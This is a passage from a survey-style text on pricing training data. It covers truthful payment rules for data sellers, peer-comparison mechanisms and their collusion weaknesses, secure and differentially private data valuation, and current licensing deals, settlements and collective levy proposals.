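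Some of the failures also result from how payment is defined. Several of the methods limit or reweight gradients without rejecting any seller, so a buyer who makes a fixed payment for each acceptance pays every seller, including the malicious ones. These methods were designed to protect the model, not to decide who deserves money.

### Misstated costs

Sellers may also lie about what their data costs them in preparation work and lost privacy. Fan and colleagues study a market in which each seller reports its cost, and the amount of data taken from each is set to maximise the buyers' benefit minus the reported costs. They prove that if sellers are paid by leave-one-out value, they generally do better by misreporting, and they argue that the same holds for Shapley value.

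Suppose clinics A and B hold identical records worth $20,000 to a buyer. Preparing the records would cost A $5,000 and B $8,000. The market needs only one set, so it chooses the clinic that reports the lower cost. If both are honest, it chooses A.

Under leave-one-out, A gets no payment, because the buyer would lose nothing if the market bought from B instead. A therefore loses the $5,000 it spent preparing the records. A can avoid this loss by claiming a cost of $9,000, so that the market chooses B. Preparing the records then costs $3,000 more than necessary.

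Under the Shapley value, each clinic gets $10,000 because either could have supplied the records alone. The market pays both, even though it chooses only one to do the work. A makes a profit of $5,000 if it reports its cost honestly, but if it claims a cost of $9,000, B does the work and A keeps the full $10,000. B has the same incentive, so each would try to report a higher cost than the other while staying below $20,000.

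A truthful payment rule, under which no participant gains by misreporting, must separate a seller's pay from its own claim. Fan and colleagues adapt two such rules from auction theory. The Myerson rule, which Agarwal and colleagues used to make buyers bid honestly, becomes for a seller

ĉ · f(ĉ) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral taken from ĉ upwards.

Here ĉ is the reported cost per unit of data, and f(u) is the amount of data the market would buy if the seller reported a cost of u. The first term covers the reported cost. The second pays the seller for every higher cost it could have reported while still making a sale.

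In the example, the market buys A's full dataset if A reports a cost below B's cost of $8,000, and buys nothing from A if it reports more. A is paid its reported cost of $5,000 plus the $3,000 difference, or $8,000 in total. Any other report below $8,000 would bring the same payment. If A's true cost were $9,000, it could win the sale by reporting $7,000, but it would still be paid only $8,000 and would lose $1,000.

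The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule pays a seller for the benefit its presence brings to everyone else. The payment is the buyers' benefit minus the other sellers' costs, less what that figure would be without the seller. With A in the market, the buyer gains $20,000 and B has no costs. Without A, the buyer would still gain $20,000 but B would spend $8,000, leaving $12,000. A is therefore paid the $8,000 difference, the same as under the Myerson rule.

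| Payment rule | A's profit if honest | A's profit if it claims $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −$5,000 | $0 |
| Shapley | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Myerson, or Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | $3,000 | $0 |

Leave-one-out differs from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule only in ignoring the other sellers' costs. Under leave-one-out, a seller therefore gains when the market replaces that seller's data with someone else's, however expensive the replacement is.

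Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest that covers every seller's costs and gives no seller a reason to misreport them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment is the same when the market can choose any amounts, but it can be higher when there are constraints, such as shares of a training mixture that must add up to 100%. Both rules take a lot of computation. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule requires recalculating the amounts with each seller left out in turn, and the Myerson rule requires recalculating them for every higher cost that a seller could have reported.

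In a simulation, three sellers helped a buyer estimate an average, and one of them had a true cost of 5. Under Shapley payments, that seller earned the most by reporting a cost of 8, which made the outcome about 8% less efficient. Under leave-one-out payments, it also did best by overstating its cost, though the paper gives the best report as 9 in one place and 6 in another.

The truthful rules are vulnerable to collusion. If B agreed with A to report $19,000, A's payment would rise from $8,000 to $19,000 and the two could share the extra money. The rules also assume that the market knows what the data is worth to the buyer. When buyers' valuations are private too, Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can make everyone honest, choose the best allocation, leave nobody worse off and avoid a subsidy at the same time.

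Suppose a dataset is worth $10,000 to the only buyer and costs the only seller $6,000. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule keeps both honest by charging the buyer $6,000 and paying the seller $10,000, so someone else has to supply the missing $4,000.

### Checking data against everyone else's

A contributor who reports costs honestly may still submit false data, and a group of clinics may have no trusted validation set for detecting bad records. The market's operator could instead compare each contributor's data with everyone else's. If the others submit genuine records of the same kind, a contributor is likely to match them best by submitting genuine records too.

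*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a payment rule based on the Cramér-von Mises test, which compares two samples by the share of each that falls below various thresholds. A simple version for one contributor and one variable, such as the length of hospital stays, works as follows.

1. Pool the records from all the other contributors and pick one at random as the threshold, such as a stay of 4 days.
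2. Calculate the share of the remaining pooled records at or below the threshold.
3. Calculate the same share for the contributor's records.
4. Square the difference between the two shares. This is the contributor's loss, and a lower loss earns a higher payment.

If 60% of the pooled stays last 4 days or less and the contributor's figure is 58%, the loss is 0.0004. If the contributor adds invented short stays that raise its figure to 75%, the loss is 0.0225. For images or text, the mechanism uses a pretrained network to turn each example into an embedding, repeats the comparison for each number in the embedding and averages the losses.

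Larger honest datasets tend to have lower losses because chance affects their shares less. For a continuous variable, the expected loss in the simple version is one sixth of (1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of records from the contributor and m is the number in the pool. With a pool of 10,000 records, increasing n from 100 to 1,000 reduces the expected loss from about 0.0017 to 0.0002. This gives contributors a reason to collect more real data.

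A supplier can still gain by inventing data under the simple version. Suppose a clinic has only two records, both of patients with a certain disease. Its records give a rate of 100%, but the true rate is probably lower, so the clinic can bring its figure closer to the true rate by inventing a few healthy patients. To prevent this, the exact version of the mechanism starts from a prior, which is a description, agreed before anyone sees the data, of which rates are plausible. It then uses the submitted records to make the best possible prediction of the pooled share.

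The market's prediction from the clinic's two genuine records is 67%, given a prior centred on 50% and weighted as heavily as four records. If the clinic adds two invented patients with the disease and two without, the prediction falls to 60%. This is worse on average because the market treats the invented patients as real evidence. Clinton and colleagues prove that a contributor cannot lower its expected loss by changing its data if everyone else is honest.

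A suitable prior is hard to specify for images or text. The version without one is similar to the four steps above, except that the market can mix some of the pooled records into the contributor's data to make its share less noisy. The researchers prove that a contributor can reduce its expected loss by at most a quarter of (1/n + 1/m) by lying, where n now includes the mixed-in records and m excludes them. This limit doesn't rule out a lie that removes most of the loss, because an honest contributor's expected loss is already no more than that amount and losses cannot be negative. Mixing in more pooled records tightens the limit but makes the contributor's own data matter less.

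The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a contributor with 500 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset doubled its submission by adding sentences from a small language model, and its average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 questions, the loss rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Invented pictures of flowers also increased the loss. Standard statistical tests exposed these fabrications too, so the new mechanism's main advantage is protection against lies that nobody has tried yet. Only the version with a prior fully provides that protection.

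The differences in loss are small, so the market must scale them up to create a real incentive. If it paid each clinic $10,000 × (1 − loss), the honest clinic with a loss of 0.0004 would get $9,996 and the one that padded its data would get $9,775.

The mechanism assumes that all contributors draw their records from the same population. A clinic that treats mostly elderly patients would have longer stays than the rest and a higher loss, even if every record were correct. Its data might be what the model lacks. The gradient marketplaces had the same problem, where honest sellers with unusual data lost their pay.

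The choice of features also limits what the comparison can detect. If the market checks age, blood pressure and diagnosis separately, a clinic could shuffle the diagnoses among its patients without changing its loss. Detecting this would require features that combine these variables.

Collusion is a more serious weakness, because the proof covers only the case where one contributor lies and all the others are honest. Suppose seven of ten clinics agree to submit invented records in which 90% of stays last 4 days or less, while the true figure is 60%. An honest clinic is compared with the pooled figure from the other nine, seven of which are lying, so that figure is about 83% and the clinic's loss is 0.054. For a colluding clinic, the pooled figure is 80% and the loss is 0.01. The colluding clinics are therefore paid more than the honest ones, and any one of them would earn less if it went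 back to its real records.

One operator with seven accounts could do the same without persuading anyone. Song and colleagues left mutual checking out of their benchmark because they expect it to encourage cartels and unfair ratings of competitors. A market that relies on such comparisons needs evidence from outside the group, such as a random sample of records that it checks against the original files.

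## Valuing data before sale, protecting it, and how contributors are paid today

Buyers want to know what a dataset is worth before paying for it, but calculating its value usually requires the data itself, and a seller who hands that over for testing has little left to sell. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to test data in a direct sale. The seller can send the dataset to the buyer, who might keep a copy, or the buyer can send its model and test data to the seller, who then has a reason to overstate the dataset's value. Exchanging only intermediate results, such as gradients, isn't safe either, because a buyer may be able to reconstruct some of the records from them.

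### Samples and closed environments

The simplest remedy is to show the buyer a sample, but this works only if the seller doesn't choose it, because a seller could pick only correctly labelled records. Suppose 20% of the labels in a clinic's 10,000 records are wrong. A random sample of 100 records will probably have between 12 and 28 wrong labels, so a buyer who checks them gets a fair idea of the quality.

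Even a random sample doesn't show how much the full dataset would improve the buyer's model. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, propose training small models on samples of the data in a sandbox, a closed environment, and extrapolating the results. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% with 1,000 records, 18% with 2,000 and 16.2% with 4,000. Each doubling removes a tenth of the errors, so 8,000 records should lower the rate to about 14.6%. The researchers acknowledge that such forecasts have mainly been tested on certain kinds of data and models, and may not work as well for others, such as tables of patient records.

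Whoever runs the closed environment could see everything in it. Special processors can hide data even from the machine's owner, but Wang and colleagues object that they are expensive, require trust in the manufacturer, and have suffered a growing number of successful attacks. The researchers prefer secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to calculate a result from several parties' private data without revealing the data.

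| Remedy | What the buyer sees | Whom the parties must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Some of the records | The seller, unless the choice is random | Shows quality better than value |
| Closed environment | The result | The operator | The operator can see the data |
| Special processor | The result | The manufacturer | Physical attacks |
| SecDVA | The result | A platform that must not collude | Very slow |

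### How SecDVA works

SecDVA estimates how much a seller's dataset would help fine-tune a buyer's transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models. The trading platform helps with the preparation but never sees the data.

1. The seller publishes a commitment to the dataset. This is a code that reveals nothing about the records but would no longer match if the seller changed them.
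2. The platform generates random numbers that don't depend on anyone's data, and gives each side a part of them.
3. Each side splits its private numbers into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other side. For example, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99, the number 7 could become 52 and 55. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 7.
4. The seller proves that its shares match the commitment.
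5. The two sides calculate the dataset's value from the shares. If a built-in check detects cheating, the honest side stops.
6. The two sides combine their shares of the result and learn the dataset's value.

Adding secret numbers is easy, because each side just adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires the platform's random numbers. The platform chooses a and b, calculates c = ab, and gives each side shares of all three. To multiply two secret numbers x and y, the two sides reveal only e = a − x and f = b − y, which look random, and then use

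xy = c − e·b − f·a + e·f.

If x = 3, y = 4, a = 10 and b = 6, then e = 7 and f = 2, and the answer is 60 − 42 − 20 + 14 = 12.

Training a large model this way would take far too long, so SecDVA estimates the effect of training. It assumes that the model's outputs change in proportion to its parameters, and calculates two sets of parameter changes, both starting from the buyer's current model. One set, d, is the change that would fit the seller's data, and the other, t, is the change that would fit the buyer's test data. The dataset's value depends on how far d moves the model in the direction of t:

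(d · t) / (t · t).

Suppose t is (2, 1). A dataset with d = (1, 0.5) scores 0.5, because it makes half the change the buyer's task requires. A dataset with d = (−1, 2) scores zero, because it moves the model in an unrelated direction. The final value also depends on how far the model's current predictions are from the correct answers on the test data.

To calculate d exactly, the two sides would have to compare the gradients of every pair of the seller's records, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 records. SecDVA compares each record only with the others in its batch of 32 and with a random 1% of the dataset, which reduces this to just over a million pairs.

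### What SecDVA protects against, and what it costs

The protocol is designed to work even if the buyer or seller cheats during the calculation, but it assumes that the platform follows the rules and doesn't collude with either side. If the platform colluded with the buyer in the multiplication example, they could work out the seller's secret number, x = a − e, because the platform knows a and the buyer sees e. Wang and colleagues argue that a data-trading company or large cloud provider would not risk its reputation by colluding.

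The commitment ensures that the seller delivers the same dataset that the buyer evaluated, but it cannot show that the records are true. Only the seller makes a commitment, so a buyer could enter an unsuitable test set to get a low value and then use that value to bargain down the price. SecDVA also gives one value for the whole dataset, so it cannot identify wrong labels or divide a payment among patients.

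The researchers tested the protocol on a small image classifier and used only its last attention layer to save time. Calculating the parameter changes took 2.4 hours on a single processor thread, and the two sides exchanged 6,674 gigabytes over a fast local network. Sending that much data over a 1-gigabit connection would take about 15 hours. The researchers describe the 2.4 hours as the time for one batch of data. If a batch is the usual 32 images, valuing 10,000 images would take about a month without more processors. Without the cryptography, the same method took about 200 seconds in a test with datasets of 10,000 images.

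The estimates were fairly accurate in 18 tests without cryptography. Their correlation with the researchers' measure of true value ranged from 0.83 to 0.97, compared with −0.61 to 0.90 for In-Run Data Shapley. However, each correlation is imprecise because each test compared only five or six datasets.

### What a data value can reveal about other people

Secure computation hides the data but not what someone can work out from the result. This is a particular risk when a market tells people what their own records are worth, because those values also depend on everyone else's records.

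Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Bob's record is in a dataset of patients with a certain disease. The insurer knows enough about Bob to submit a near-copy of his record. It might be paid $20 for the copy if Bob's record isn't in the dataset, but only $10 if it is, because two nearly identical records share the credit. A low payment would therefore suggest that Bob has the disease.

*Threshold KNN-Shapley* tests an attack that uses changes in nearest-neighbour Shapley values to infer whether a record is in the dataset. Across nine datasets and eight settings for the number of neighbours, the attack's ROC AUC ranged from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.77 and was usually below 0.65. The attack was often weak, but the researchers did not try to find the strongest possible attack.

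Published values could also help an attacker choose whom to target. *SHAPr* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2021) found that scores based on Shapley values can predict which training records are most vulnerable to attacks that infer from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data.

### Why differential privacy conflicts with data values

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit what a published result reveals about any one person. It adds random noise so that including or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The probability can rise by at most about 11% when ε = 0.1, and to at most about 2.7 times its original value when ε = 1.

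*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) explains why differential privacy conflicts with data valuation. Differential privacy requires a result to stay nearly the same when one record changes, but a data value measures how much one record changes the result. If a market publishes everyone's values, the noise that protects a contributor also hides how much their record contributed.

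The conflict is less severe if each person learns only the value of their own record. That value can depend on their record as much as necessary, as long as it reveals little about anyone else's. But the noise must still hide the largest effect any other record could have on that value.

Fu and colleagues estimated Data Shapley values for a dataset of handwritten digits, then changed one label and estimated them again. With the usual random-order sampling, the largest change in any value was 4.6 times the average size of the values. Noise large enough to hide such a change would overwhelm most of the values. Some of the change may have been sampling error, since a cruder sampling method gave a ratio above 100. But the largest possible change could be greater than the one they found.

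Limiting the size of each score reduces the noise needed, but a suitable limit can be hard to choose. In one test of influence functions, most scores were close to zero, while a few were around a million times as large. With scores like these, a low limit makes the most influential points look the same as many others, and a high limit requires so much noise that most scores become meaningless.

Another approach adds the noise during training. Differentially private training limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise at every step, so the saved copies of the model already protect everyone's data. If the validation examples are public, people can use those copies to calculate TracIn scores for their own records without learning more about anyone else's.

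Fu and colleagues tested this with a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images. For each test image, they compared the 100 highest-scoring training points with those from a network trained without noise. The overlap was 47% with ε = 4 and only 52% with ε = 68, which gives practically no protection, so much of the mismatch may come from ordinary variation between training runs. Noise during training made the scores only slightly worse at finding wrong labels. However, the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover a published list of suspected errors, because each record's score depends on its own private data.

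### A method with a privacy guarantee

*Threshold KNN-Shapley* describes a version of nearest-neighbour valuation with a privacy guarantee. Its classifier uses all training points within a fixed distance of the validation record, rather than the K nearest. The Shapley value of a person's record then depends on other people's records only through three numbers: how many there are, how many are within the distance, and how many of those have the same label as the validation record.

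Adding or removing one person changes each of these counts by at most 1, so modest noise is enough to protect that person. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the usual formula gives each count noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5. That much noise hardly matters for a validation patient with 2,000 neighbours, but it would obscure the counts for one with five. The privacy loss also adds up over the validation records, so using more of them requires more noise or a weaker guarantee.

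The market calculates everyone's values from the same noisy counts, so people who compare their values can't get around the protection for someone outside their group.

The researchers changed 10% of the labels in each dataset and measured how well the private values identified the changed labels. On three datasets with ε = 0.1, the ROC AUC was 0.88, 0.82 and 0.93. Ordinary nearest-neighbour Shapley values, with enough noise added to give the same privacy guarantee, did no better than guessing. The new method does not protect the validation records, and the market's operator still sees all the data. The researchers recommend combining differential privacy with secure computation to hide the data from the operator too.

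### Licences, settlements and hourly pay

Most known payments for training data do not depend on its measured effect on a model. Jia, Oala and colleagues collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals, 24 of them with OpenAI as the buyer. Only 16 disclosed an amount, and these totalled about $677 million. Six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the data, and only one of those disclosed its earnings, which were $2,500. The list leaves out private deals and includes relatively few from outside the United States, so it doesn't show the size of the whole market.

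Many licences pay a fixed sum. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, for example, is worth about $250 million over five years. The money often goes to whoever controls a large collection, not to the people who created it. Reddit had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, but paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

Small publishers have less bargaining power. Direct deals can bring in up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest groups (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At $0.001 a page, a publisher would need 50 billion paid page requests a year to earn that much. Even large publishers may find such deals harder to get, since the big agreements appear to be slowing down (Pachal, 2026, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*).

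Some payments result from lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. This came to about $3,000 per book, regardless of how much each book had helped its models. Jia and colleagues also cite two privacy settlements by Meta, of $1.4 billion and $725 million. Each is larger than the disclosed total for all 73 data deals, though neither was a payment for AI training data.

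AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write and check training examples, often for an hourly rate. These workers know in advance what they will earn, but they get the same pay whether or not their examples improve the model.

### Paying for contributions to AI answers and music

AI search is one of the easier places to track whose content a system uses, because it retrieves web pages when it answers a question. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), a Creative Commons article, explains that a system can divide those pages into numbered passages and cite the ones that support its answer. But the article cites a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading AI models with search gave no sources.

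Google's pilot programme for AI answers pays publishers when their content contributes to responses in Gemini or Google's AI search features, according to Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026). Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in September, in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, that Google had been quietly expanding the programme. Digital Matters warns that some widely repeated details come from a single source.

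The payments vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, reports that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year, while small and midsize sites receive payments equal to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Rijo also asks what determines the payments and who can check them. If only Google can measure a publisher's contribution, the publisher has no way to dispute a low payment.

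A newer scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective, offers a shared licence for content used in AI search. In November, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that Yahoo was the first company to sign up, so the collective has had little time to pay anyone.

Both schemes pay for content used in answers, which is different from its value as training data. A model may have learned a lot from an article that never appears in its answers, and it may use an article in thousands of answers without having been trained on it.

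In music, the Canadian rights organisation SOCAN, which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, has partnered with the start-up Musical AI. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) explains that Musical AI's software analyses a generated song, estimates how much each source recording or composition influenced it, and produces a report that others can use to calculate royalties. Creators must first agree to let AI systems use their work. Payments are still only planned, as the title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) indicates. SOCAN has approved Musical AI as a provider, but this approval is not an independent test of whether the software's estimates are accurate.

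Influence is hard to verify in music because similarity is easy to mistake for it. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows users which training songs are most similar to a generated one, and the 26 people who tried it were very positive. But a high similarity score does not by itself show that a song influenced the result. A generated blues song might resemble a particular recording because both follow a pattern found in thousands of other songs, in which case removing that recording from the training data might change nothing.

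None of these schemes is known to use Shapley values, Banzhaf values or any other average of marginal contributions.

### Collective levies

A levy charges AI companies a share of their revenue and distributes the money collectively, so there is no need to measure each work's influence. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes such a levy for the EU. It would apply to any company that sells access to AI models in the EU if those models were trained on publicly available content, wherever the training took place.

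The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund. In return, owners of publicly available content could no longer opt out of AI training individually. They could still put their work behind a paywall and sell licences to it. The proposal exempts research and the release of open-source models, but a company that sells access to an open-source model would have to pay.

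Most of the fund would go to creators and other rights holders through the organisations that already collect royalties for them, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would go to institutions that maintain publicly available content, such as libraries, museums and open knowledge projects. For example, if a company earned €1 billion in the EU and the levy were 2%, it would pay €20 million. With a 70/30 split, creators and rights holders would get €14 million and the institutions €6 million. These percentages are illustrative, since Open Future does not specify the size of the shares. The proposal would not affect payments for content that AI systems retrieve to answer questions.

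Other proposals favour compulsory payment. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* describes an Indian government working paper from December 2025 that would require AI developers to share revenue with registered rights holders. The article criticises the paper for offering nothing to the wider commons, such as Wikipedia. In Britain, the University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* proposes a compulsory licence, a trust, public disclosure of training data, and audits.

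A voluntary scheme can divide money the same way but may not raise much. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model trained only on licensed material, has contracts that work much like a levy. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that the large commercial developers, which earn most of the money, would never join such an arrangement voluntarily.

### Measured influence or simple rules

Jia and colleagues want payments to reflect how useful the data is. They propose estimating the value of a group of datasets with sandbox tests, basing the price on that estimate, and dividing the money by a method such as the Shapley value. Buyers would know better what they were paying for, and contributors who received a share of later revenue would have a reason to keep their data accurate.

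Their plan depends on knowing where the data came from. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information, so in many cases nobody would know whom to pay. They also acknowledge that contributors might manipulate the measurements and that suppliers of easily replaced data could be forced to accept very low prices. They have not built or tested the system.

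Open Future argues that individual licensing, even when it works well, can't cover most of the content used for training. It leaves out small creators and also small AI developers, who can't negotiate thousands of contracts. Pachal argues that publishers deserve a fee for the whole library behind AI answers, as well as for the articles that appear in them.

Cost is another argument for simple rules. If a €20 million fund pays two million people, each gets €10 on average. Spending €5 per person to measure influence would use up half the money, and the results could still change with the random seed or the performance measure. A €5 million payment to a large supplier, however, could justify an expensive evaluation.

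Simple payment rules also have problems. Like a fixed price per data point, paying the same amount for every registered work rewards volume, even if people produce the works quickly with AI. People who never registered get nothing, however useful their work was. Someone must also decide how to divide the money among musicians, journalists and museums, and without a measure of what each group's data is worth, that decision depends largely on bargaining power.

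Some people object to putting any price on personal data. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that such data is an extension of the person and should not be treated as an ordinary commodity. They accept that the money made from personal data raises questions of fair distribution, but under their approach a patient's rights over a medical record would not depend on how much it improves a model.
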